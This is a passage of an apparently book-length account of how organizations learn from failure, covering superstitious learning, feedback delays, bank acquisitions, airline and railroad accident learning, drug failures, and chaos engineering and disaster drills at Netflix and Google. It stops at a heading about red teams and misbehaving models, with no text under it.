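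### Superstitious learning

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner dropped food into pigeons' cages at regular intervals, whatever the birds were doing. The pigeons began to repeat what they had been doing when the food first arrived, such as walking in circles. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes similar superstitious learning in organizations.

This can happen when an organization's results barely depend on what it does. In very good times almost any routine meets the target, so the organization becomes attached to whichever one it happened to try first. In very bad times no routine works, so it keeps switching between them.

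Targets can cause the same problem. If a company sets each year's target at roughly last year's result, it will beat or miss the target largely by chance. A sales director who reorganized the department in a lucky year will probably credit the reorganization. Companies also promote managers on their results, and Levitt and March argue that this leaves top executives with too much faith in their ability to control risks.

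Superstitious learning is a problem for the strategy of small losses too. A company can abandon a sound routine after a small loss that the routine didn't cause, and feel that it has learned from failure.

### Banks that bought other banks

Maurizio Zollo, a strategy professor then at the business school INSEAD, looked for superstitious learning among American banks that had bought other banks. Zollo (2005) explains in *Superstitious Learning Revisited* that experience makes people both more competent and more confident, but their confidence can grow faster. He thinks this is especially likely when people can't tell how well they did, because they may then treat the number of deals they've completed as a measure of their skill. He calls this a "confidence trap". It differs from causal ambiguity in that people are unsure how good the result was, rather than what caused it.

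His example is Banc One, which had a lot of experience moving acquired banks onto its own computer systems. When it bought a Colorado bank that had already started moving to a different new system, Banc One tried to complete both moves at once, and a long period of instability followed.

In 1996 Zollo surveyed the largest bank holding companies in the United States, and 51 of the 164 eligible ones replied. He could use only 29 of the replies, mainly because he needed banks that had made several acquisitions. These 29 banks had made 167 acquisitions between 1986 and 1995.

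One well-informed manager at each bank rated its acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". For each acquisition, Zollo calculated the share of the bank's earlier acquisitions that the manager had rated in the top two categories. He then compared this share with the bank's stock return over the three years after the acquisition, relative to companies of similar size and valuation.

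Managers' ratings of their acquisitions were almost uncorrelated with the stock returns that followed (r = 0.06). But banks whose managers rated a larger share of past acquisitions as successes did worse on the next one. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the size of the two banks, the quality of the acquired bank and other factors.

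The association was stronger at more experienced banks. In Zollo's fullest model, it was about 14 points for a bank with average experience and 32 points for a bank with one standard deviation more, or about ten extra acquisitions. Zollo considers this the better test of a confidence trap. It wouldn't be obvious why experience strengthened the association if the only cause were banks trying harder after acquisitions they thought had gone badly. The published version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (2009), reports the same pattern.

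The evidence has some weaknesses. The 167 acquisitions came from only 29 banks, so they are not all independent. A bank's stock return over three years also reflects much more than one acquisition. The managers rated all the acquisitions afterwards, so a manager disappointed by a recent deal may have remembered earlier ones as better than they were. That would produce the same negative association even if managers had not been overconfident at the time.

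Other research on acquisitions is mixed. Zollo cites a study by Haleblian and Finkelstein in which performance first fell with experience and later rose. They suggested that new buyers apply the lessons of one deal to others that only look similar, and learn to tell the difference after enough deals. Zollo also cites Matthew Hayward's test of Sitkin's theory, in which companies with small losses on past acquisitions did better on the next one than companies with gains. Small losses may help by keeping managers from becoming overconfident, even if the managers learn little about what caused the losses.

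### What helped the banks

Banks did better if they had developed more written guides and other tools for acquisitions, such as checklists, integration manuals and staffing models. Zollo thinks that writing a manual forces people to explain what they did and why they think it worked, and that reviews after each deal make them share their mistakes. Confidence was less harmful at banks that had bought both strong and weak banks than at those whose purchases were all alike.

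Zollo concludes that confidence did no harm at banks with far more tools than average, but his estimates support this only for banks with average experience. Having one standard deviation more tools offset the association by 19 points, enough to cancel the 14 points estimated at average experience but not the 32 at higher experience. Banks with more experience tended to have more tools, so many of the banks with the most tools were probably still overconfident. A count of tools also doesn't show whether anyone examined past deals honestly, since a bank could have a staffing model and a training package without ever having asked why a merger went badly.

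### What delay does to learning

Even if managers measure a result accurately, they may connect it to the wrong action because it arrives late. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, studied this with computer models in which four learning rules, some simpler and some more rational, each repeatedly divided resources between activities. Their earlier *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* mentions that factory managers face such choices, because some uses of their time bring results now and others later.

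All four rules found the best division when they were given the correct length of the delay, but learning was much slower when the length was wrong. In many cases the simulated managers wandered from one division to another or settled on a bad one, and the more rational rules had the same problem.

Suppose a factory manager moves some workers from production to improving the machines. Output falls at once, and the improvements take six months to raise it. If the manager expects results within a month, the move looks like a failure, and the manager sends the workers back to production. When output rises later, the manager will probably credit that decision.

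People in experiments have similar trouble, though the evidence on delay is less tidy. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, asked students at MIT to run a simulated company for 30 periods at a time. They had to keep inventory close to a target while sales varied at random. In most trials, the amount they produced also affected sales, either weakly or strongly, and either at once or after two or four periods. A player's score was the lowest possible cost divided by the player's actual cost, so 1 was perfect. Averaging the scores Diehl reports for each condition gives:

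| Effect of production on sales | No delay | Two periods | Four periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The average was 0.70 when production had no effect on sales. A stronger effect clearly made the task harder, but the length of the delay made no detectable difference. Diehl told the players how long the delay would be in each trial, so they never had to guess it, which fits the finding from the computer models. But he also told them how strongly production would affect sales, and they still did worse when the effect was stronger.

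Only nine players finished the experiment, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of delay. Delay did hurt performance in an experiment that Diehl and John Sterman published in 1995, as it has in many other experiments.

One reason is that people forget what they have already done. Suppose a shop is 20 units short and deliveries take four weeks. A manager who orders 20 units every week until the first delivery arrives will have ordered 80, and the shortage will become a surplus of 60. The manager then stops ordering, and the shelves eventually empty again. Because these swings come weeks after the orders that caused them, the manager may well blame customers for them.

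Delay also makes people rely more on their prior beliefs. In the experiment in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (2023), managers were more confident in their initial beliefs than other participants, so they did worse when the task didn't work the way they expected. Like Zollo's study, this result suggests that experienced people can be at a disadvantage when feedback is poor.

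### How many changes could explain one bad result

Delay makes it hard to tell which change caused a result. Suppose a chain of 60 shops makes one change on the first day of each month, raising prices in January, changing suppliers in February, and so on. Each change takes six months to affect sales. On July 1, before that month's change, sales fall.

If the managers know that the delay is six months, they can blame the price rise. If they don't know, any of the six changes from January to June, alone or in combination, might have caused the fall, which leaves 63 possible explanations (2⁶ − 1). The managers will be tempted to blame June's change because it is the most recent. If they reverse it, they leave the price rise in place and add a seventh change, whose effect won't appear until the following January.

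A recession or a new competitor, rather than the changes, could also have caused the fall, and a control group can help rule this out. Suppose the chain had left ten shops as they were. If their sales fell just as much, the cause was probably outside the company. If their sales held up, at least one of the six changes probably caused the fall, but the managers still wouldn't know which.

To narrow the cause down to one change, they need to withhold the changes separately. They could divide 30 of the shops into six groups of five, withhold a different change from each group, and make all six changes in the other 30 shops. If sales fell everywhere except in the shops that kept the old prices, the price rise is the likely cause. If sales also held up in the shops that kept the old supplier, the price rise and the change of supplier probably did damage only in combination. With five shops in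 a group, chance differences between shops could still hide a small effect.

The other solution is to make changes less often:

| Months between changes | Changes per year | Changes that could explain the fall | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 63 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a six-month pause, only the price rise could be responsible, unless the cause was outside the company. But the chain can then try two ideas a year instead of twelve. Levitt and March describe the same trade-off. They argue that organizations making frequent small changes tend to drift at random, because they alter the situation before they understand it, while those that change more slowly learn more about one option and less about the others.

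A control group is usually better than a pause because it lets the chain keep making changes and helps rule out outside causes. But many important decisions don't allow one. A bank can't acquire a competitor in half of its branches and compare them with the rest, so it may have to wait before the next acquisition to understand the last one. Waiting also puts a firm at a disadvantage when competitors don't wait, a problem that AI developers share.

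The example is simpler than real life in one way, because the whole effect of each change arrives at one time. A real price rise might drive away some customers immediately and others when their contracts end. Knowing the delay would then not be enough to separate the effects of several changes, because they would overlap in the same month.

### The hot stove effect

A wrong lesson does less harm if later experience corrects it. Jerker Denrell and James March (2001) pointed out that people often don't get that experience, because they avoid whatever they believe is bad. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

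Suppose 1,000 companies each try a new way of running a project. Their old method reliably saves $60,000 per project. The new one is equally likely to save nothing or $200,000, so it saves $100,000 on average. Each company uses whichever method has saved it more on average.

About 500 companies save nothing on the first try and go back to the old method. They have drawn the wrong conclusion from one unlucky result, and that mistake can last indefinitely because they never use the new method again. The other 500 save $200,000, which makes the new method look better than it is. But they keep using it, so their estimates gradually get closer to the truth.

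The effect biases learners against anything new or variable, even when they draw reasonable conclusions from what they have seen. It also makes Sitkin's advice risky, because a company that runs a small trial, quickly notices that it has failed and drops the idea has met most of his criteria but may have dropped a good idea. Drug companies that give up patents early could be making this mistake, and their records wouldn't show it, since nobody finds out what an abandoned drug would have earned.

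One remedy is to decide in advance how many trials to run before judging the result. If all 1,000 companies had committed to three tries, only about 125 would have saved nothing on all three and given up. The other 875 would have saved an average of at least $67,000 per project and continued. A company can afford to repeat a trial only if each failure costs little. This is a better argument for modest stakes than the idea that one small failure teaches a great deal.

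Zollo's banks seem to have had the opposite problem. They thought too well of their acquisitions and kept making them. Their opinions didn't become more accurate with experience, probably because the banks couldn't see how badly some of the deals had gone. Making more acquisitions corrects an overly favorable impression only when the disappointing results are visible.

### Learning from samples of one or fewer

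In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued that organizations can learn from events that happen only once, and even from events that never happened.

One way is to examine an event in more detail. An acquisition counts as a single case in Zollo's statistics, but it consists of hundreds of decisions about staff, branches and computers. Many of these have visible consequences within days, long before people know whether the acquisition was profitable. People in different departments also notice different things, so a bank that asks all of them will learn more than one that asks only the executive in charge.

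Organizations can also study near misses, as airlines do, or construct hypothetical histories by working out how events would have gone if one thing had been different. Levitt and March argue that people can discuss an imagined disaster more freely than a real one, where disputes about responsibility and legal liability get in the way of understanding what happened. But they warn that hypothetical histories introduce their own errors, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

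The size of that error depends on how well people understand the process. When Jackie Stewart's drive shaft failed at Monaco, investigators needed only one failure to find the bad batch of couplings, because they knew how a drive shaft works and could examine the parts. They could reasonably conclude that the car would have kept going with a sound coupling, even though nobody could rerun the race.

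Nobody understands mergers very well, so people can disagree about why one failed. If a bank's acquisition fails, critics can say that the bank should never have made the purchase, and supporters can say that it should have integrated the two companies faster. Levitt and March observe that a policy's supporters tend to interpret its failure as a sign that the organization did not pursue it vigorously enough. Leaders may also blame a failure on circumstances, as heart surgeons seem to, while their opponents blame the leaders. More detail may not settle such a dispute, because both sides can use it to support their explanations.

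One safeguard is to turn the explanation into a prediction that people can check. The explanation of Stewart's breakdown implied that other couplings from the same batch would be weak, which engineers could test in a workshop. Banc One could have predicted that its next conversion would go smoothly if the acquired bank had no other system change under way. That test is weaker, because one smooth conversion could be luck, and slower, because the bank would have had to wait for another acquisition. If a bank blames a failed merger on a "clash of cultures", its explanation is even harder to test, because it first has to decide what a merger without such a clash would look like.

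## Learning from other companies' failures in airlines, railroads and banks

A bank that buys a competitor every few years has few acquisitions of its own to learn from. It would have many more cases if it could also learn from other banks' acquisitions, and it would not have to pay for the bad ones. Vicarious learning looks like the cheapest way to learn from failure, and perhaps the most honest, since observers have no reason to defend what went wrong. The heart surgeons in Massachusetts seemed to learn when their colleagues' patients died but not when their own did.

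A company's disaster could be an ideal small loss for its competitors, because it is too large to ignore but does them almost no harm. To learn from it, they have to know that it happened, why it happened, and whether their own companies are similar enough for it to matter.

### The failures that observers miss

Jerker Denrell, one of the two researchers who described the hot stove effect, pointed out in 2003 that companies see a biased sample of other companies. Failed companies usually disappear, so anyone who looks at an industry sees mostly survivors. Business books and magazines add to the bias by concentrating on successful companies.

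Suppose 1,000 companies start out, half of them cautious and half bold. Every cautious company earns a 5% return. Half of the bold companies earn 20%, and the other half lose 20% and close.

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Average return of all companies | 5% | 0% |
| Companies still open | 500 | 250 |
| Average return of companies still open | 5% | 20% |

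A manager who studies the 750 survivors will find that bold companies earn four times as much as cautious ones. The manager may then copy a strategy that earns nothing on average and closes half the companies that try it.

Studying only the failures would be misleading too. All 250 failed companies were bold, but that would also be true if only one bold company in ten had failed. In that case the bold companies would have earned 16% on average, and boldness would have been the better strategy for anyone who could accept the risk. To judge a strategy, the manager needs to know what happened to every company that tried it.

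Even complete records may not be enough. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell thinks people call the same decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. He also concedes that counting failures won't reveal what makes companies succeed, because many other things, including chance, affect their results.

### Airlines with varied accidents

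Airlines can't easily hide their failures, so they are a better test than most companies of whether organizations learn from each other's failures. But even when airlines have the same information, they don't all act on it. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them.

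Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) use that example to introduce *Learning from Complexity*, a study of why some airlines learn more than others. They examined 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, and asked whether airlines learn more when the causes are alike or when they vary.

Some accidents have a single cause, while others have several. In 1995 a Delta flight attendant suffered a serious injury in turbulence because she had not sat down when the pilot told everyone to. Investigators listed six causes for a 1997 accident at Southwest Airlines. Birds flew into an engine, and the pilot aborted the takeoff improperly. A flight attendant then ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, consulting the other attendants or finding out where the suspected fire was. The airline also had not trained all its crew members to work together.

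The researchers sorted causes into 23 categories and measured their variety with this formula:

Variety = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the share of the causes that fall into category *i*. An accident with one cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. The researchers calculated the variety within each accident and also across all an airline's accidents and incidents in the previous three years, giving older ones less weight.

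Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes across events was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. The same increase in variety within single events was associated with about 0.9 fewer. Airlines that had made many errors of one type did not make fewer errors of that type later, except when the accidents had only one cause.

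An airline executive told the researchers how having different kinds of failures can help a company learn. A pilot at the airline had taken off without de-icing the plane, and ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. Because the accidents were so different, the airline looked for something they had in common instead of just blaming the pilot for one and the mechanics for the other. It found that they had all been hurrying to meet its goal of on-time departures. At NASA, repeated foam damage had the opposite effect, making a search for underlying causes less likely.

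This finding complicates the condition that the cause be clear, because airlines seem to have learned more from accidents with several causes, which are harder to understand than accidents with one. But professional investigators had already worked out the causes for the airlines, and a thorough investigation may both find more causes and lead to better repairs. If so, the airlines may have benefited more from the investigations than from the variety of causes. The study's three-year window makes it less vulnerable than the rocket research to the statistical problem with running totals.

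Varied causes helped mainly specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. Generalist airlines, which have more mixed fleets, had fewer accidents and incidents (2.8 per 100,000 departures, compared with 7.4 for specialists). Their record did not improve when their own accidents had more varied causes, but it did improve as the total distance flown by all US airlines grew.

Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalists learn more from the rest of the industry, perhaps because they have departments that analyze its data or because regulators put more pressure on them. But they acknowledge that the industry's total distance flown also grows as aircraft improve and rules become stricter. A generalist airline could have become safer by buying newer planes without studying anyone else's accidents, so this is fairly weak evidence that generalists learned from other airlines.

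### When railroads look to other railroads

Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin measured learning from other companies more directly in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007). They used the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 and compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, the rate it would have considered satisfactory.

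When a railroad's accident rate was far from that level, the railroad benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Baum and Dahlin argue this is because companies close to their targets refine what they already do, while companies far from them search more widely. If so, a railroad with a satisfactory record is less likely to use what others have learned, which is a problem if it most needs to learn about a kind of accident it has never had.

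Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to the same industry and period to study how lessons spread between companies. Railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, and much of this learning came through outside agencies. An agency can recommend changes after investigating one accident, or a regulator can step in after noticing a pattern across many. The agencies' recommendations helped more than their analyses. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are too important for organizations to learn from alone. In 2018, Madsen and Desai, who did the launch study, had also written about the role of bodies that act for a whole industry.

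A railroad may not need to work out for itself what to learn from a competitor's derailment, because an investigator can do that and tell it what to change. But a railroad that follows a new rule may have fewer accidents without anyone there understanding why. It may be no better prepared for a slightly different accident that the rule doesn't cover.

Recommendations also do nothing if nobody carries them out. In 1980 a train carrying vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that can cause cancer, derailed in Muldraugh, Kentucky. The accident injured four crew members and forced about 6,500 people to leave the area. Investigators concluded that badly worn rail contributed to the derailment. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) use the accident to illustrate a pattern in which the industry opposes safety reforms, the regulator fails to act, Congress gives way and another disaster follows. The three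 large railroads in their story did not dispute the findings and said they were committed to safety.

### Failures and near-failures of banks

Banks have more ways than airlines or railroads to hide trouble, at least for a while. In *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, Kim and Miner (2007) asked whether US commercial banks learned from other banks and thrifts that failed or nearly failed. Thrifts are savings institutions that mostly make home loans.

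Failures and near-failures in a bank's own area did more to improve its chances of survival than those elsewhere. Banks in the same town often lend to similar businesses and depend on the same employers, so one bank's bad loans can be a useful warning to its neighbors. A distant failure may reflect conditions that don't exist locally.

Another possible explanation is that when a bank closes, the remaining banks in town gain some of its customers, which might make them more likely to survive even if they learned nothing. This explains the benefit of near-failures less well, because a bank that recovers continues to compete. Its staff can also tell other banks what happened, whereas the staff of a failed bank may have scattered.

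*An Advantage of Newness* examined how new US banks learn from established ones. New banks have the most to learn from others but lack the background knowledge to make sense of it. The study estimated that the share of learning from other banks that took place through a bank's own experience was twice as large for new banks as for established ones. New banks therefore seem to understand other banks' lessons partly by doing the work themselves.

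In *Learning to learn from failures*, Desai (2016) found that railroads' operating experience affected how well they learned from accidents. Other companies' failures therefore can't entirely replace a company's own experience. They are more useful to a company that already does similar work and can tell which details matter.

### What drug companies learned from torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was a heart drug that Pfizer hoped would replace Lipitor, its best-selling product. It blocked a protein called CETP, which moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Pfizer had spent $800 million on the drug by December 2, 2006, when late-stage trials showed that it increased the risk of death and heart problems. Pfizer ended the project immediately.

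Several competitors were developing drugs that acted on the same protein, CETP. According to *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019), AstraZeneca ended its project, while Roche and Merck kept theirs and tried to improve them. Merck slowed down to study CETP's basic biology.

These companies had plenty of reason to pay attention, and the failure was public and closely related to their own work. But its cause was unclear. If blocking CETP was itself dangerous, all the drugs were likely to fail. If torcetrapib had some other harmful effect, a different drug might be safe. AstraZeneca's decision made sense if the first explanation was right, and Merck's and Roche's decisions made sense if the second was.

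Merck's drug did not raise blood pressure, which Garzón-Vico and colleagues count as a benefit of learning from Pfizer. But Merck had presumably chosen its molecule before Pfizer's trial ended, so it may just have had a better molecule. Normal blood pressure also doesn't show that a drug prevents heart attacks.

Pfizer had no other CETP drugs to improve, and its managers were busy cutting 10,000 jobs, so other companies were better placed to learn from its failure.

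Garzón-Vico and colleagues then looked for the same benefit in a much larger sample of 1,749 drugs of biological origin that had entered human trials and that companies launched or abandoned between January 2000 and March 2015. Companies abandoned 85% of them. The researchers used data from the 79 companies that had both launched and abandoned drugs to estimate how past failures and successes affected a drug's chance of failing.

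| Increase of one standard deviation in | Estimated chance that the next drug fails |
|---|---|
| Competitors' late-stage failures in the same field | Rises from 93% to 96% |
| Competitors' successes in the same field | Falls from 95% to 92% |
| The company's own late-stage failures | Falls from 95% to 93% |
| The company's own successes | Falls from 94% to 89% |

The researchers expected the opposite of the first result. They suggest that companies don't try hard enough to learn from competitors' failures. But some diseases are harder to treat than others, so a company and its competitors may fail for the same scientific reasons. The researchers adjusted for each field's past failure rate, but that may not have removed all of the difference in difficulty.

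The study also counts every abandoned drug as a failure. If a company sees a competitor's drug harm patients, realizes that its own drug will do the same, and stops the trial, it has learned the right lesson and prevented further harm, but the study counts this as another failure. A better test would be whether companies abandon doomed drugs earlier, and at lower cost, after a competitor's failure.

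A company's own early- and middle-stage failures had no detectable effect on whether its later drugs eventually reached the market. Like the launch data, this is some evidence against the idea that organizations learn from small losses. A first-stage trial costs around $25 million and a late-stage one around $255 million, so managers may pay much closer attention to late failures. But the earlier study of lapsed patents found that small failures were associated with better research, which might take many years to affect whether drugs reach the market.

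### How aviation passes lessons on

Several bodies collect and explain failures for the whole airline industry, so airlines don't have to rely on watching one another. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so it can criticize the FAA's rules as well as an airline's conduct.

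The Board publishes its findings and recommends changes to airlines, manufacturers and regulators, but it can't force them to comply. US law keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to fight its conclusions, though they may still worry about their reputations.

Investigators can do little about a mistake that nobody reports. If a pilot mishears an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude for a minute, there may be no damage and no outside witness. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report such events confidentially to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. NASA analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards and add reports to a database that anyone can search.

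The FAA agrees not to use these reports to punish people, unless they involve an accident or a crime. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the person reported within ten days. NASA has no power over pilots' licenses, so a pilot can describe a mistake without confessing it to the regulator. These arrangements give people across the industry some of the protection that Edmondson found in the better-led hospital units.

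In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It studies accident records and other safety data, estimates which remedies would prevent the most deaths, and asks its members to adopt those voluntarily. A joint team can coordinate remedies that no single member could carry out alone, such as a warning system that manufacturers must build, airlines must buy and pilots must learn to use.

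The team set out to reduce the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and it reported a reduction of 83%. But better aircraft and training would have prevented some deaths anyway, and there was no similar group of airlines without a safety team for comparison.

Older accident records make it hard to credit any one institution with the improvement in airline safety. Haunschild and Sullivan cite figures showing that American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 7.7 by the late 1960s, before NASA's reporting system existed, and then to 3.8 in the early 1980s.

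As on hospital wards, the number of reports isn't good evidence. Recorded incidents rose substantially after the FAA introduced a computerized surveillance system in 1984. Dahlin and Baum's railroad study is stronger evidence that outside bodies help, because it links those bodies' recommendations to what happened at individual companies.

The Federal Railroad Administration has tried some of aviation's methods on the railroads. It introduced confidential reporting of close calls and a program in which workers observe one another and point out risky behavior. In its own rather general assessment, the agency describes the effects as positive but limited in scope.

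### Why competitors would share

Airlines have a good reason to share safety lessons with one another. A crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from others and lead to new rules for all of them, so an airline gains little by keeping a lesson to itself. AI developers may have a similar reason to share if one company's accident would bring restrictions on the rest.

Drug companies have less reason to share their failures, since an explanation may save a competitor years of work. Garzón-Vico and colleagues note that companies must by law disclose the designs and results of their clinical trials within a set period. Such laws can make up for a weak motive, but they work best for facts that a regulator can specify in advance, such as the number of deaths in a trial. It is harder to make a company reveal which early doubts its managers ignored.

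According to UW–Madison, Anne Miner, Kim's coauthor on the bank study, has found that spreading best practices throughout an industry also makes companies more alike, and therefore more vulnerable to the same change in conditions. If every bank responds to a competitor's failure by moving its money into the same supposedly safe investment, a fall in that investment's value could threaten all of them at once.

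Miner thinks industry leaders face a trade-off between helping every company adopt the best-known practice and allowing enough variety that some companies fail. One compromise is to share the facts about a failure but let companies choose their own remedies. Some will choose badly, but others can learn from that too, as long as somebody keeps a record of the companies that don't survive.

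## Failures caused on purpose at Netflix, at Google and in AI tests

Some software companies break parts of their own systems on purpose, during working hours, and repair the weaknesses they find. This lets them learn without waiting for an accident at their own company or a competitor's. It is probably the closest any industry has come to Sitkin's planned failures, and AI developers do something similar when they test their models.

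### Chaos engineering

Netflix runs on thousands of servers. Each feature, such as search or recommendations, is a separate program called a service, and the services send each other requests. Engineers write backup code for when a service fails. If the recommendation service stops responding, for example, Netflix can show everyone a list of popular titles instead. But backup code seldom runs, so nobody can be sure it works. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors.

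Netflix's engineers first built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. They later turned the idea into a general method called chaos engineering. They start with a measure of normal behavior, which at Netflix is the number of videos users start each second. This number follows much the same pattern every day, and the engineers predict that it will stay normal if a particular part fails. They then make that part fail for a small group of users, leave a control group alone, and look for a difference between the groups that would disprove the prediction.

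Netflix causes these failures on its live service because a test copy would never behave exactly like the real one. It also automates the experiments and keeps repeating them, because its software changes hundreds of times a day and a backup that worked last month may not work now.

The method meets several of the five conditions for learning unusually well. Results arrive within minutes, and the engineers know which fault to look at because they introduced it. Using real customers also makes it easier to keep the stakes low while learning something that applies beyond the test. The telephone company in Edmondson's example limited the stakes by testing on easy customers, whereas Netflix does so by testing on a few customers chosen at random.

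### One experiment in numbers

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of Netflix's bookmark service, which remembers where a user stopped watching. If the service fails, users should still be able to watch videos, although they will have to find their place again.

In this example, the bookmark service gets its requests from a group of 180 servers. Netflix's testing platform makes two small copies of the group, with two servers each. It picks 1% of users at random and sends their requests through one copy, where everything works. It sends another 1% through the other copy, where every request to the bookmark service fails.

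The blast radius of a test is the part of a system, and the number of people, that it can harm if it goes wrong. Netflix limits it by running experiments only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays and by allowing them to affect a combined maximum of 5% of the traffic in any region. The platform also receives a count of successful and failed video starts every second, and it stops the experiment if users are having too much trouble.

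Suppose users in each group try to start 10,000 videos during the experiment, and 50 attempts fail in the control group and 500 in the test group. The engineers would learn that the bookmark service matters more than they thought. The experiment would have caused about 450 extra failed starts, compared with about 45,000 if the same fault had affected all of Netflix.

If 60 attempts fail in the test group, the engineers can't tell whether the ten extra failures are due to chance. Chance alone would produce a difference of ten or more about a third of the time, but Netflix could also have stopped working on a brand of television that accounts for 0.1% of attempts. Basiri and colleagues describe this as a real problem. They could have included more owners of rare devices in each test but were reluctant to expose those customers to more risk.

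### What Netflix learned

In one experiment, the engineers delayed a service's answers by about 900 milliseconds. The program waiting for those answers could handle only a limited number of requests at once. If the limit is ten, Netflix's usual default, and answers normally take 50 milliseconds, the program can handle 200 requests a second. With the delay, each request takes 950 milliseconds and the program can handle only about ten a second, so most users get the backup. The engineers solved this by making the program give up on slow answers sooner. This was a complex failure in Edmondson's sense, because a slow service, a long wait before giving up and a low limit combined to cause it.

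The experiments missed some problems. The engineers once tested how the rest of the system would handle errors from a particular service, and it coped. Later, in a real incident, the service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs used to find them. This was a different kind of failure, and the lesson from the test didn't carry over to it.

Few teams at Netflix used the platform regularly when they had to design their own experiments, so the central testing team wrote software to design and run them automatically. The software runs only experiments classified as safe. It skips services that have no backup and services whose failure is known to stop people watching. This is sensible because breaking a part that everyone knows is fragile would teach the engineers little. But someone still has to repair that part, and the automatic experiments don't provide a reminder to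 do so.

There is less evidence that chaos engineering reduces outages. The 2017 paper calls Chaos Monkey a success because Netflix engineers now routinely design services to survive the loss of a server. The 2019 paper reports that the automatic experiments uncovered several badly chosen time limits and some services that mattered more than their owners had realized. These findings are useful, but all the authors worked at Netflix, and neither paper estimates how many outages the company avoided. Netflix could have compared teams that used the platform with teams that didn't, although the teams that volunteered were probably more careful to begin with.

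Other companies may also be doing something milder than Netflix and calling it chaos engineering. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of practitioners' writing on chaos engineering, found many sources that discuss defining normal behavior and forming a hypothesis. It found fewer that discuss experimenting on the live system, which is what makes Netflix's results likely to carry over.

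### Google's disaster drills

According to *Google DiRT*, Google's engineers started a program of disaster drills in 2006 because an emergency is much easier to analyze when it isn't real. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes the program from inside the company. Once a year, hundreds of employees spend several days dealing with failures that a central team has caused. The drills test people as well as software, so the team keeps some managers and experts from helping.

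In one drill, the team simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California by shutting down a data center. Some employees had planned to move their services onto their own office computers if this happened. But the team had also disconnected the headquarters, because a real earthquake would have hit the offices too. The shutdown then broke the system that checks passwords, which locked most teams out of their computers. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

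Each team's backup plan may have looked reasonable on paper, but the backup and the original were in the same place. A test of the software alone might have missed this flaw. An earthquake would also have revealed it, but at a time when Google needed the backups.

Google also had a written emergency communications plan that told people to join a conference call. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. Fixing the first problem exposed the second, which is a good reason to repeat drills.

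The drills have caused real outages and some lost revenue, so the harm isn't always as small as planned. Teams at Google can also exempt a service from a drill by admitting in advance that it would fail. This prevents pointless outages, but a service can stay exempt year after year while its team works on something else.

### Findings that nobody acts on

*Weathering the Unexpected* warns that tests have almost no value if nobody fixes the problems they reveal. It reports that Google had fixed "several" of the problems from the earthquake drill by the next drill, which suggests that some remained. Netflix's platform doesn't repeat a failed automatic experiment until somebody looks at the result, so ignoring a result also stops further testing of the same fault.

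Public emergency drills have the same weakness. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. They still hadn't finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later.

Nobody gets hurt in a drill, which makes drills safe but also easy to ignore. A drill interrupts the routine, as Sitkin wanted, but the routine resumes afterward, and repairs have to compete with everyone's ordinary work. NASA's managers similarly let their deadline for explaining the Atlantis foam loss slip.

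### Red teams and models trained to misbehave

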